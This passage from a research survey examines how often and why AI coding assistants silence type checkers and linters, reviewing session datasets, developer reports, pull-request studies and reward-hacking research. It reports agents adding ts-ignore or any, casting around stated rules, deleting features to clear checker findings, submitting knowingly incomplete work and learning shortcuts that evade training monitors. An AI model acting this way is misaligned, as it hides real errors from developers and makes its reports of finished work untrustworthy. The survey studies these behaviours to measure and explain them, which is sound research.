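The method also misses many suppressions. Developers often keep their rules in a file that the agent loads at the start, or in the linter's configuration, but the researchers counted an explicit constraint only if it appeared in the quoted conversation. They did not count suppressions that nobody objected to. If the developer objected but had never stated a rule, the episode might count as a faulty implementation or a misreading of what the developer wanted. The researchers also cut the middle out of long agent messages, which could remove a suppression comment before the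 model read the text.

Constraint violations made up 49.49% of the episodes on the command line and 32.26% of those in editors. Because these are shares of episodes, not of sessions, they don't show that command-line agents break rules in half of their sessions, or that they break them more often than agents in editors do.

| | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes of any kind per user message | 0.132 | 0.051 |
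| Share of episodes that violated an explicit constraint | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Constraint violations per 100 user messages | about 4.3 | about 2.5 |
| Constraint violations per 100 sessions | about 28 | about 34 |

The last two rows are estimates calculated from the published figures. The per-message estimate is rough, since it assumes that long and short sessions had the same mix of problems. Command-line agents broke stated rules less often per message but slightly more often per session, partly because their sessions ran longer. The trend over time also needs caution, because constraint violations grew as a share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026 while the number of episodes per message fell.

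The appendix gives seven examples, one for each type of problem. Only one involves a static check, and none involves a type error. A developer's website would not build because the build service treated ESLint warnings as errors, including one about an unused variable. The agent replied that the files named in the log did not exist in the project and blamed old server settings. The developer ran the build again and got the same messages. The agent had misdiagnosed the problem rather than suppressed the warnings, but the lint problems remained.

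Tang and colleagues released the descriptions and quotations for episodes from repositories with permissive licences. Searching these for terms such as `ts-ignore` or `eslint-disable` could get closer to a count, but it would count complaints that mention the terms rather than suppressions.

The SWE-chat dataset has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 prompts. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that users in its Claude Code sessions pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Including the times users interrupted the agent in the middle of its work, the figure is 50.2%.

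This is many times the 0.051 episodes per message that Tang and colleagues found on the command line, though the two datasets overlap. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. Baumann and colleagues labelled each prompt separately, and a correction can just supply information the agent lacked. Tang and colleagues could merge several complaints into one episode and told their model to leave out doubtful ones. The 46% measures how often developers redirect agents, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents hide errors.

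Both datasets lean towards early adopters who publish their sessions. About 16% of the SWE-chat sessions come from the code repository of Entire.io, the company whose tool records the sessions. SWE-chat usually has no record of a session if the developer gave up on it and threw the work away.

### What individual developers describe

Individual developers give fewer numbers but describe the behaviour. The most detailed account is Justin Le's *LLMs Will Cheese Your Types* (2026). Le writes all his programs in Haskell, a language with an unusually expressive type system, and had used coding agents on many of his projects since the beginning of the year. He mentions Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.8 but doesn't say which model produced which example.

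Two of his examples are plain suppressions. In one, the assistant adds `-Wno-incomplete-patterns` to a file to make it compile. The flag turns off the warning about functions that don't handle every possible case, and the assistant justifies this by saying that the missing case never occurs in normal operation. In the other, it adds an ignore comment for HLint, a Haskell linter, to get around a rule against `error`, a function that stops the program when called. A programmer could have a good reason for either change, but in Le's experience the assistant nearly always makes them because they are the easy way out.

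Le's other examples leave less evidence in the code. He would plan a function around a precise type, and the assistant would write it with a looser one. When the plan called for a list that cannot be empty, the assistant used an ordinary list and checked for emptiness when the program ran. When a fixed set of options lacked the one it needed, it accepted any text instead of adding the option. These edits prevent errors from appearing rather than silencing existing ones. The stricter type would have forced the assistant to correct every piece of code that passed in the wrong kind of value.

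Sometimes the assistant kept a type and misused it. One of Le's programs had a fixed list of errors, including one for an unknown user that carried a piece of text. When a request named an invalid group, the assistant reported it like this:

```haskell
Left (UnknownUser ("Invalid group: " <> group))
```

The compiler accepts the line because text is valid there. Any code that reacts to unknown users will now also react to bad group names. In other versions, the assistant invented a database error with the code -1 or reported that somebody had cancelled the request. Le says he saw all of these in work by leading models.

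He also reports that assistants rarely weaken the types of existing functions, and more often force new code to fit them. TypeScript developers complain about something closer to the opposite. *Your CLAUDE.md Is a Wish List, Not a Contract*, an undated post from the end of 2025 or later, describes agents that cast values to another type and mark fields as optional instead of correcting the types.

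In the post's main story, Claude Opus 4.6 had three rules to follow from the author's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads: use TypeScript, never use `any`, and prefer static types to guessing at runtime. The agent hit a type error because a type was inconsistent across three files. The author says correcting the type in each file would have taken about a minute, but the agent added a cast at the call site instead. When the author asked why, the agent quoted all three rules and called its edit a "direct violation of instructions". The author went back to the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

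The agent could reproduce the rules when the author asked, but that doesn't show what led to the cast, since the agent wrote its explanation afterwards in reply to an accusation. The edit itself is less open to doubt, and is a clear case of an assistant clearing a type error in a project whose written rules called for a proper fix.

The author claims to have supervised agents over thousands of sessions and still catches violations every week. This is the closest any of these accounts comes to a frequency, but it covers broken instructions of every kind. The complaints that the post collects from elsewhere are also about instructions in general, not static checks. One user of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, estimated that rule files work about 20–25% of the time, and someone claimed in Claude Code's public issue tracker that half of all usage goes to asking the model again to follow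 its instructions.

### A suppression that may not come from the model

In *Latest version adds ignores on save*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, a user reports that the editor adds an ignore comment whenever they save a file with a lint error, such as an unused variable. The user was writing TypeScript and JavaScript in version 1.7.17, built on 29 September 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 selected as the model. The first person to reply asked which ignore comments "the model" was adding. The user answered, but the thread closed automatically before anybody confirmed a cause.

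The description suggests a fault in the editor at least as much as in the model. The user had not asked an agent to fix anything, and the comment appeared every time they saved. Code editors can run automatic fixes when somebody saves a file, and linter extensions commonly offer a fix that inserts a comment to disable the rule. A fault in these features would add the same comments whichever model was in use, or if no model was in use at all. But the thread links Sonnet 4.5 to unwanted ignore comments, so anyone who collects complaints by searching for those words would probably count it as a case of a model hiding errors. *Latest version adds ignores on save* is therefore weak evidence about models, though the user's complaint was fair and the unwanted comments hid real lint errors.

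### How far to trust the complaints

Detailed firsthand reports like Le's are good evidence that assistants suppress checks, but poor evidence of how often they do it. People write posts when something annoys them, and hardly anyone writes about an assistant that corrected a type properly. Le and the developer who wrote the CLAUDE.md post also care more about types than most programmers, so they are more likely to notice a weakened type and object to it.

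The complaints also repeatedly name Claude models, but this is weak evidence of how Claude compares with its competitors. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 79.2% of respondents listed Claude Code among the agents they used most. In the SWE-chat part of the session study, Claude models produced 94.9% of the responses that identified a model, so Tang and colleagues chose not to compare models.

Complaints look more numerous than they are because some posts repeat others. The CLAUDE.md post combines the author's own experience with forum threads, tracker issues and a Hacker News comment, so a reader who finds both the post and the threads sees the same incidents twice. Le partly avoids this by separating the failures people mention for every programming language, which mostly concern tests, from those he has met in Haskell.

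Other biases make complaints too rare. Nobody reports a suppression they haven't noticed, and most suppressions are meant to make the check pass. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 56% said they inspect changes line by line in a diff, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 38% relied on automated tests or continuous integration checks, which let hidden type errors through. Le's misused error types are even harder to catch, because a diff highlights the lines that changed and the fault is in a type definition that should have changed but didn't. If an assistant puts `@ts-ignore` above the discount calculation, the developer who merges it may notice nothing until a customer complains, and by then it may be hard to tell who added the comment.

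## How often does it appear in code that assistants write?

Suppressions that nobody notices draw no complaints, but the edits usually stay in the project's history, where researchers can count them. The most direct attempt so far is the paper on TypeScript pull requests that Lee and colleagues presented in April 2026 at MSR, a conference on mining software repositories. Its main finding is that coding agents are nine times as likely as people to add the type `any`. Agents probably do add it more often, but the factor of nine is unreliable. The study also counted types that can hide errors without checking whether they hid any.

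### How the researchers chose the pull requests

Lee and colleagues used the 26 October 2025 version of AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes 932,791 pull requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The collection includes the code changes and review comments for 33,596 of them, all from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars.

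An agent often works through a developer's own account, so researchers have to identify its work from traces. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) built the first version of AIDev. They searched for the account name of Devin's bot, the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" and branch names beginning with "codex/". For comparison, they sampled 2025 pull requests without such traces from popular projects where agents were also active.

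Lee and colleagues first used text patterns to find pull requests that dealt with types. They kept a pull request if it changed a TypeScript file and its code or description showed signs of type work, such as a new type declaration or the word "nullable". Further patterns removed false matches such as `type="button"`, which describes a button on a web page. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to judge from the title, description, commit messages and code whether each remaining pull request involved types. A second GPT-4o agent reviewed each judgment, and a pull request stayed in the sample only if the reviewer agreed.

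| Stage | Pull requests by agents | Pull requests by people |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33,596 | 5,080 |
| After the text patterns | 1,083 | 655 |
| After GPT-4o | 545 | 269 |

The paper labels the first row as TypeScript, but 33,596 is the size of AIDev's whole curated part, across all languages. Two researchers tested the filters on 50 pull requests they had labelled by hand. The patterns caught 85% of the type-related ones and classified 74% of the sample correctly. The GPT-4o stage made no mistakes, but with only 50 examples, its true error rate could still be several percent.

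The filters kept 1.6% of the agents' pull requests and 5.3% of the human ones. The results therefore describe changes in which types were part of the task, including some meant to replace `any` with a better type, rather than everyday TypeScript work.

### What the agents added

Agents added an average of 2.16 uses of `any` per pull request, compared with 0.24 for people. Lee and colleagues compared the pull requests by rank, using the Mann-Whitney U test, and found that the difference was very unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁷). The averages were 0.32 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d), which falls between the conventional values for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5).

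The agents also removed `any`, and the balance varied a good deal between them.

| | Uses of `any` added for each one removed | Different advanced type features per pull request | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 2.46 | 5.96 | 50.6% |
| OpenAI Codex | 2.34 | 5.50 | 60.3% |
| Claude Code | more than 1 | 6.74 | 50.0% |
| Devin | more than 1 | 5.79 | 42.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | less than 1 | 5.57 | 33.0% |
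| People | – | 2.66 | 25.3% |

Devin added the most uses of `any` in total, but it also had more pull requests in the sample. Copilot removed more than it added. This may reflect Copilot's assignments as much as its model, because new features need new types, and each new type is an opportunity to write `any`. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) sorted the curated pull requests by purpose, and Copilot's included more bug fixes (1,993) than new features (1,661), while Codex's included 10,019 features and 4,338 fixes.

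Type assertions and non-null assertions were also more common in agents' pull requests, but so was every other type construct that Lee and colleagues tracked, including safe ones. The average of 5.50 to 6.74 advanced features per pull request includes both safe and unsafe constructs. Agents and people differ much more on this measure (d = 1.45) than on `any`. An agent that writes more type code of every kind will also write more assertions, even if it never uses one to get past an error, so the higher count is weak evidence that agents use assertions to evade type checks.

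### Does the factor of nine hold up?

The paper's phrase "9 times more likely" is misleading because nine is a ratio of averages. Agents could have reached that ratio by adding `any` in only twice as many pull requests as people did, but far more of it each time.

The averages differ by 1.92, and dividing that by the published effect size of 0.32 gives a standard deviation of about 6. That is a very uneven spread for a count that averages about 2 and can't fall below zero. If one agent pull request in ten added 22 uses of `any` and the other nine added none, the average would be 2.2 and the standard deviation 6.6. The real distribution is surely less extreme, but a minority of pull requests must account for much of the average.

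The human average is based on only about 65 uses of `any` in total (0.24 × 269). One more human pull request with 65 uses, such as a hurried conversion of old JavaScript, would cut the ratio from nine to about four and a half. The Mann-Whitney test is much less sensitive to such outliers, so the evidence for the direction of the result is stronger than the evidence for its size.

Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for pull request size. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared merged pull requests from AIDev in all languages and found that people changed more lines and files than agents did. If that also held for type-related changes, agents would look worse per line than per pull request.

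Agents may still use `any` less densely than older code does. The projects in Bogner and Merkel's study averaged one `any` per 100 lines, and at that rate the agents' average of 2.16 uses per pull request would take 216 added lines. If their pull requests averaged more than that, they used `any` less densely than those projects did. The human average of 0.24 uses would take only 24 added lines, and it looks unusually low because a pull request about types would normally add more.

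Missing data could explain it. AIDev supplies the code changes for agents' pull requests but not for human ones. Ogenrwot and Businge had to fetch the human changes from GitHub, as did Ghaleb (2026) for *AgenTag*, a study of how to tell agents' pull requests from human ones. Lee and colleagues don't describe doing this. They must have had some human code, since they found `any` in it, but if part of it was missing, the human average is too low and the ratio too high. They have published their code and filtered data, so someone could check.

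The two groups also come from different projects, the human pull requests from repositories with more than 500 stars and the agents' from repositories with more than 100. Larger projects may be stricter about `any`, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups. However, Ghaleb found that at least 5% of the pull requests that AIDev labels as human disclose help from an agent, which makes the groups look more alike than they are.

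The comparison with people uses only additions. Cursor had the highest ratio of additions to removals, at 2.46 to 1, so the five agents together must have removed at least one for every 2.46 they added. The net increase was therefore at most about 1.3 per pull request, if both sets of figures cover the same pull requests.

A new `any` is also not always a suppression. If an agent writes `order: any` in the first draft of the discount function, the checker never reports an error for the agent to hide. Some uses of `any` are justified. The study could also undercount, since it would miss an agent that cleared the discount error by changing the order's type to `Record<string, number>`.

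Lee and colleagues conclude that agents "prioritize compilation success over long-term type soundness". Their counts are consistent with that, but they looked at finished changes, so they could not see whether an agent had run the compiler or what the output was.

The data is also old for this field. According to Li and colleagues, AIDev ends on 1 August 2025, less than three months after OpenAI released the Codex agent in the study. The results are weak evidence about the models developers use now.

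### Comments, settings and newer agents

Lee and colleagues give no separate figure for suppression comments such as `@ts-ignore` or `eslint-disable`. Their sample includes only pull requests that changed a TypeScript file, so it leaves out any that only changed settings, for example by turning off `strict` in `tsconfig.json`.

No other published count seems to fill the gap, for 2025 agents or newer ones. Dozens of teams analysed AIDev for a challenge at the MSR conference, but no other title on its programme mentions escape hatches or suppressions. One paper there covers agents' edits to continuous integration settings, but its title mentions only the edits' frequency and success, not whether they weakened a check. Li and colleagues list as an open question whether agents' pull requests conform to linters and other automatic checks.

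In the challenge paper *When AI Code Doesn't Stick*, Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026) found a reverting commit in 2.66% of 33,580 agent pull requests, ranging from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. They read 500 of those commits to find the reasons, and code quality accounted for 17.71%. That category might well include removals of an agent's type assertions, but it would also include removals of duplicated code.

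*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged Python pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, using data up to November 2025. The agents' changes led to bugs about as often as the human ones or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is indirect evidence that agents don't routinely hide serious errors, but it isn't strong, because hidden errors can take a long time to surface and the sample leaves out pull requests that reviewers rejected.

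*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents* (2026) counts `# noqa` and `// NOSONAR` (a comment that silences SonarQube) together with TODO notes, but only those already in the code before the agents started. It tested whether such markers affect how agents work and found almost no effect.

### Do reviewers accept more of it?

Lee and colleagues also report that agents' pull requests were accepted 1.8 times as often as human ones, 45.8% against 25.3%. They call this surprising, given how many more uses of `any` the agents added, and warn that projects may be building up problems for later. But they also report that 42.6% of agents' pull requests were rejected, against 2.6% of human ones. The acceptance rates are therefore hard to compare, because most of the human pull requests had been neither accepted nor rejected.

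| | Agents (545) | People (269) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 45.8% (about 250) | 25.3% (68) |
| Rejected | 42.6% (about 232) | 2.6% (7) |
| Neither | 11.6% (about 63) | 72.1% (194) |
| Accepted, as a share of those decided | 51.8% | 90.7% |

The last row gives the acceptance rate among decided pull requests, which is the accepted share divided by the sum of the accepted and rejected shares. The rate is 45.8 / (45.8 + 42.6), or 51.8%, for agents and 25.3 / (25.3 + 2.6), or 90.7%, for people.

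This doesn't prove that reviewers prefer human work, because the calculation leaves out 194 human pull requests. If reviewers eventually rejected all of them, the human acceptance rate would be 25.3%, and if they accepted all of them, it would be 97.4%. The same reasoning puts the agents' rate between 45.8% and 57.4%. That range lies entirely within the human one, so these figures can't show which group does better.

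The share of undecided human pull requests is hard to believe. AIDev contains 6,618 human pull requests, and Ogenrwot and Businge found 5,081 merged ones with usable data, so at least 77% were merged. A drop to 25% for changes that involve types would need an explanation, and Lee and colleagues don't offer one. Some of the human outcomes may be missing from their data. They do warn that agents and people may have worked on different kinds of tasks.

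The effect size for this comparison also looks wrong. Cramér's V measures how strongly two things are associated, from 0 to 1. Here it is calculated by dividing the chi-squared statistic by the number of cases and taking the square root. Lee and colleagues report a chi-squared of 27.52 and a V of 0.32, which fit a sample of 269 cases, the size of the human group alone. With all 814 pull requests, V would be about 0.18.

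In the first version of AIDev, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that reviewers accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones. *On Autopilot* (2026), which covers projects that use agents, also reports the highest merge rates for pull requests by people alone, at 78.4% for contributors who owned none of the code and 89.7% for the half who owned the most.

Codex, Devin and Copilot had lower acceptance rates for type-related pull requests than for their pull requests overall. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that 71.5% of all 33,596 curated agent pull requests were merged, 21.6% were closed without merging and 6.9% were still open. Codex had 82.6% of its pull requests merged overall and 60.3% accepted in the type-related sample. The corresponding rates were 53.8% and 42.4% for Devin, and 43.0% and 33.0% for Copilot. The gap may only mean that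 documentation and small chores are easier to accept than code.

Lee and colleagues didn't compare the acceptance rates of agents' pull requests that add `any` with those of similar ones that don't, and that comparison is needed to find out whether reviewers let weak types through. There is some reason to suspect that reviewers miss things, since Nachuma and Zibran found that half of the decided Codex pull requests had a decision in under an hour. But a quick merge can also mean that the developer had read the agent's work before opening the pull request.

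### What a good count would need

A better count would report new suppressions per 1,000 added lines and the share of pull requests that contain at least one. Together, these figures would show whether agents suppress checks often or a few bad pull requests account for most of the total. The count should also separate suppression comments, assertions, uses of `any` and settings changes, because one edit to `tsconfig.json` can affect more code than a hundred comments.

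The comparison also has to be between similar kinds of work. AIDev already labels agents' pull requests by purpose, so researchers could label the human ones the same way and compare fixes with fixes and features with features. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory* (2026) studies whether commits break the rules about code structure that projects write down for agents. It considers only commits that changed a file covered by a rule, since no other commit could break it. A study of suppressions could likewise consider only commits to code that the type checker or linter inspects.

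They then compared agent-assisted commits with other commits within each project and combined the results into a Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, in which 1 means no difference. Without the comparison within projects, a project that suppresses checks often and also uses agents heavily would make agents in general look more prone to suppressing checks.

A count of suppressions has to include removals as well as additions. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory* ignores violations that a commit only moves from one place to another, which matters because agents that reorganise code carry old suppression comments along. AIDev stores changes commit by commit. If an agent writes `any` in its first commit and replaces it in the second, adding up the commits gives one addition and one removal, although the `any` never reached the project. The fairest measure is the difference between the code before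 the pull request and the code at the end of it.

Researchers also have to determine which commits an agent wrote. The study of structural rules looked for traces of agents in commit messages, account names and pull requests, and the pull requests alone added 24% more agent commits. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) identifies the variety of fast-changing agents as the main difficulty, so a list of traces from 2025 will miss many of the agents in use a year later.

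The hardest part of measuring how often assistants suppress checks is separating justified suppressions from the rest. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes using agents to add types to old projects. In work like that, an `@ts-expect-error` with a clear explanation can be better than a fix that changes how the program behaves, but a raw count would include it along with the unjustified suppressions.

Researchers could sort many cases by running the tools. If they delete a new `@ts-ignore` and the checker reports no error, the comment wasn't suppressing anything. If an error appears, a person can read the code and judge whether the message was right and how hard a proper fix would have been. A rough version of this test for `any` is to replace it with `unknown`, which the program can't use without first testing the value. That would bring back an error in the discount function.

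The people who judge the remaining cases should not know whether an agent or a person wrote the code. If they used the categories from Liargkovas and colleagues' Java study, they could compare their results with the study's human baseline.

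## Why do coding assistants do it?

Finished code doesn't show why an assistant silenced a check. The reasons lie in what the assistant could see while it worked and how its developers trained it. Several explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true. Most of the evidence concerns related shortcuts, such as deleting code or tampering with tests, so it supports some explanations much better than others.

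### A loop that ends when the messages stop

A coding agent is a language model inside a program, usually called a harness, that runs the model's commands and adds the output to the conversation. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding model and described the simple harness they used in *FrogNano*. If the model's reply contains a command, the harness runs it and requests another reply. Otherwise, it treats the reply as the final answer and stops. The model's reply therefore determines when the work ends, and the output of the last check is often the best evidence the model has that the work is finished.

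*Opera* (2026) describes a system that gives agents written advice while they work, and gives an example of the loop from one session. The agent had to change a function in Proton Mail's web client so that it accepted any text as a label and still passed the type checker.

At turn 37, the agent ran `tsc --noEmit`, which checks types without producing JavaScript, and got two errors. One concerned the function's return value, and the agent cleared it at turn 38 by editing the return statement. The other arose where the function searched for the label in a list of known labels, because TypeScript rejects a search for arbitrary text in a list whose type allows only certain values. The agent read the file that defines the labels, ran the compiler again and got the same error. The advice system pointed it back to the faulty line and suggested the type `readonly string[]` for the list, meaning a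 list of texts that the code can't modify. That type is accurate, since every label is text. The next compiler run, filtered to the function's file, printed nothing, and the advice system marked the problem as solved at turn 51. Other files still had 31 errors.

The agent fixed this error properly, but an `@ts-ignore` above the search or an assertion that the text was a known label would have produced the same empty output. The program would also have run the same way. The comment would have caused harm only if it later hid another mistake on that line.

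In the discount function, the agent gets one compiler message, adds an exclamation mark, and runs the compiler again, which now reports nothing. Finding out what a missing discount means for the shop would take several more commands and would not improve the compiler's output.

An experiment with deleted files comes closest to measuring this effect. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests for ten open-source projects. Most broke a project rule, such as a ban on console output in service code. Three Claude models, running in Claude Code, then tried to repair each pull request five times in each of three set-ups. In the first, the agent worked without a checker and was told to review the changes and fix any problems. In the second, a commercial checker, CodeAssure, gave the agent the location of each problem it found and the goal of the repair. It also reported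 when the agent had removed a file that the pull request had added. The third set-up was the same as the second, but with the deletion report turned off.

| Model | Working alone | With the checker | With the checker, deletion report off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 7 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 2 | 29 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 0 | 17 |

The figures are the number of runs, out of 125, in which the agent removed the defect by removing the new feature, usually by deleting its file. With the deletion report off, deleting a file could clear a finding without being reported, and the agents removed the feature in 14% to 23% of runs. With the report on, they almost never did. Fable then repaired the defect in all 125 runs, according to a program that inspected the final code, and 116 of the repairs also compiled and kept the feature. It could therefore have repaired nearly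 all the defects that it deleted with the report off.

The loop doesn't seem to fully explain the deletions, because Fable also removed the feature when it had no checker findings to clear. It did so in 44 runs without a checker, compared with 17 runs with the checker and no deletion report. Wynter had asked the agents working alone to keep their changes minimal, which may have encouraged deletion, and deleting a file that breaks a project's rules can look like a reasonable review decision. The study is also limited as evidence about static checks because Wynter's company sells the checker, and because the agents could neither compile code nor edit the rule files, which prevented them from using some of the usual ways to silence a check.

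The loop also can't explain an `any` that an agent writes in its first draft, before it has run a check.

### Rewards that can't see a suppression

Companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, usually by running tests, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, explains that a score from tests depends only on the final state of the code, not on how the model got there.

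Suppose the task is to repair the discount function and the only test uses a discount of 20. An agent that looks up what a missing discount should mean scores 1, and so does an agent that adds `@ts-ignore`. A reward based on tests alone doesn't penalize the suppression, but it doesn't favor it either. To favor it, the reward would need to include something else, such as credit for a clean build or a penalty for effort.

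Kim and colleagues put a price on effort. From the third of five training rounds, they reduced the reward for successful attempts that used too much text, to stop the model's reasoning from growing longer and longer. For an attempt that wrote *n* tokens (words or pieces of words), with a free allowance of *N*, the reward was

R = 1 if n ≤ N, and R = 1 − α ln(n/N) if n > N,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Take an allowance of 10,000 tokens and an α of 0.1 as an illustration. A suppression that takes 10,000 tokens earns 1, and a repair that takes 20,000 earns about 0.93. Training then compares eight attempts at the same task and reinforces each according to how far it scored above the group's average. If four attempts failed, three were short successes and one was the long repair, the short ones would get about 16% more reinforcement than the repair. Kim and colleagues didn't look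 for this effect, and their training tasks were in Python, where many projects have no type checker to silence.

A reward based on a static check can favour suppression more directly. By default, Pylint scores a file as 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + other messages) / statements. A ten-statement file with one error and no other messages scores 5. Either correcting the error or adding a comment that disables the rule raises the score to 10.

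In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two models to write short programs, using a reward based on Pylint. They compared it with rewards based on tests, on similarity to a reference solution, and on whether the code could be parsed. One of the models, DiffuCoder, solved 67.1% of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, after training on the Pylint reward, compared with 53.9% after training on tests. On the harder LiveCodeBench the gain was much smaller, from 14.9% to 15.5%. A model that had mainly learned to disable Pylint's rules would be unlikely to solve more problems, so these results are evidence against widespread gaming in this set-up. But the models wrote programs from scratch and had no failing check to silence.

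With a reward for code that parses, DiffuCoder scored 7.3% on LiveCodeBench, about half its score with a reward based on tests. Ouyang and colleagues think the parsing reward encouraged valid code that did the wrong thing. A reward for a clean build is stricter but has the same weakness. Published methods seem to use static checks as rewards only rarely. Of the eight earlier methods that Ouyang and colleagues list, only one used them this way.

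There is better evidence that training on tests encourages other shortcuts. The Qwen researchers trained two versions of a model, one of them with a monitor that penalised suspicious behaviour, mainly looking up the published solution. Averaged over three benchmarks, 28.57% of the unmonitored model's attempts both passed the tests and triggered the monitor, compared with 0.56% of the monitored model's. So a model trained this way learns a shortcut that the reward can't detect, at least when the shortcut makes success more likely.

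The same team also trains on the reactions of users, who are senior engineers at the company. If an engineer accepts a result and moves on to a new request, the labelling instructions treat this as implicit approval, or as neutral if the signal is unclear. An engineer who hasn't noticed an `@ts-ignore` would probably do the same, so the method would not penalise the suppression and might reinforce it.

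### What the lists of shortcuts leave out

Researchers list the shortcuts they want to catch, but none of these three lists has an entry for silenced static checks. *The Verification Horizon* has seven kinds of shortcut, of which the most common were code that fits only the visible tests (30.00% of attempts) and searching the project's history for a future fix (21.11%). Kim and colleagues used 17 codes, some of which only select attempts for closer inspection. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, by Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), has 54 categories.

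| List | Nearest entries | Would they cover a silenced check? |
|---|---|---|
| *The Verification Horizon*, 7 behaviours | Tampering with the evaluation set-up, including continuous integration settings (8.25% of attempts) | Perhaps, if the agent edits the integration settings, but not a comment or an `any` |
| Kim and colleagues, 17 codes | Tampering with the test environment; catching every exception to hide the reported failure | No |
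| Deshpande and colleagues, 54 categories | Hiding exceptions in tests; adding complex type annotations for show | No |

Kim and colleagues' rules come close to covering suppressions. They count edits to configuration files as tampering, and one of the files they name, `setup.cfg`, can also hold mypy's settings. But the edit must change which tests run or how the tests judge the code, so switching off mypy there would not count. Their entry on exceptions describes a shortcut much like a suppression, because the agent hides the reported failure instead of removing its cause, but it applies when the program runs, not when a tool reads the code.

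The omission of suppressions from the lists makes sense because the researchers were looking for behaviour that raises a score without solving the task, and silencing a type checker doesn't raise a score that comes from tests. A monitor built from these lists would therefore miss suppressions. We also can't tell from the lists how often the models suppressed checks, because nobody counted suppressions.

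None of this proves that training causes suppressions in commercial assistants, whose makers rarely publish their rewards in detail. A good experiment would count the suppressions a model writes on tasks in a typed language, before and after reinforcement learning. If the number didn't rise, training models to pass tests would be a poor explanation.

### Errors that are expensive to fix

An agent may also silence an error because a proper fix is hard or would use too much of its context, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Every compiler message uses some of that context.

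*In Support Of Shitty Types* (Ronacher, 2025) describes informal trials with coding agents. Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, likes strongly typed languages and expected types to help. When the agents worked without a type checker, they wrote types but largely ignored them, and the code ran. With the checker, the results got worse. The agents got the code running first and ran the checker only at the end, so they found their type errors late, sometimes got stuck trying to fix them, and used up a lot of context. Running the checker after every edit used even more context.

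Complicated types made the problem worse. Ronacher gave agents the type definitions of TanStack Router, a TypeScript library with unusually elaborate types, and found that the models guessed. When they hit type errors, they tried "all kinds of manipulations, none of which are helpful". In Python, where the type checkers disagree with each other, models had trouble with errors from tools other than mypy. They did much better with Go, which Ronacher credits to its simple types and strict compiler.

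He gives no numbers, and his trials date from August 2025, several model generations ago. He doesn't mention suppression, so the link is an inference. An agent that has little context left and can't interpret an error has good reason to use `as any`. Go's better results fit this explanation, but they also fit the loop explanation, since Go's compiler offers few ways to silence an error and an agent has to deal with it some other way.

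Suppressing a warning takes less effort than fixing it, even for tools that suppress warnings responsibly. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a system that first decides whether a warning is a true or false positive, then fixes or suppresses it. Its agent can look up definitions, find every use of a function and draft a plan when fixing a warning, but to suppress one it only needs to read the lines, write the change and report that it has finished. The paper calls suppression the more straightforward job.

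Kim and colleagues found some evidence that models knowingly submit incomplete work when a task is hard. Failures from about the 80th step onwards were the rarest kind, but in almost all of them the model understood the task and submitted a change it had acknowledged was incomplete, often after judging the task too hard. In the Qwen data, attempts that tampered with the evaluation set-up succeeded 41.47% of the time, compared with 59.99% overall. This gap is consistent with agents tampering when they are stuck, although the tampering may also have caused some of the failures.

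Wynter's results suggest that lack of ability is not the main cause. Among runs without a checker in which the defect disappeared, the agent had removed the feature in 27% for Haiku, 34% for Sonnet and 44% for Fable, the largest model. If lack of ability were the main cause, Fable should have had the lowest share. Fable also cleared many more defects, so its total may include harder ones. But its repairs in runs with the checker suggest that it often deleted code it could have fixed.

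### Habits learned from human code

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in huge collections of writing and code. Human programmers suppress checks too, so a model trained on millions of their files will sometimes suppress them in similar places.

In *LLMs Will Cheese Your Types*, Justin Le suggests that models neglect types because of a different part of their training data, the enormous amounts of untyped Python and React (a JavaScript library for building web pages). This could explain why his assistants accepted an ordinary list and checked whether it was empty when the plan called for a type that can't be empty, since that check is the normal solution in an untyped language. His theory explains suppression comments less well, because a project without types has no type checker to silence.

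Imitation alone does not easily explain how often assistants suppress checks. If they only copied people, they would do it about as often as people do, but the agents in Lee and colleagues' study added more `any` than people did (though the size of the difference is doubtful), while GitHub Copilot removed more than it added. Finished files also rarely show the error message that led to a suppression, so a model can learn from them where suppressions appear more easily than how to respond to an error. Models may learn that response more directly from forum answers, since many of them pair an error message with the quickest way to get rid of it.

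Researchers could test the idea by training two models on the same code, with the suppressions removed for one of them. No one seems to have done this.

### Shared types and narrow instructions

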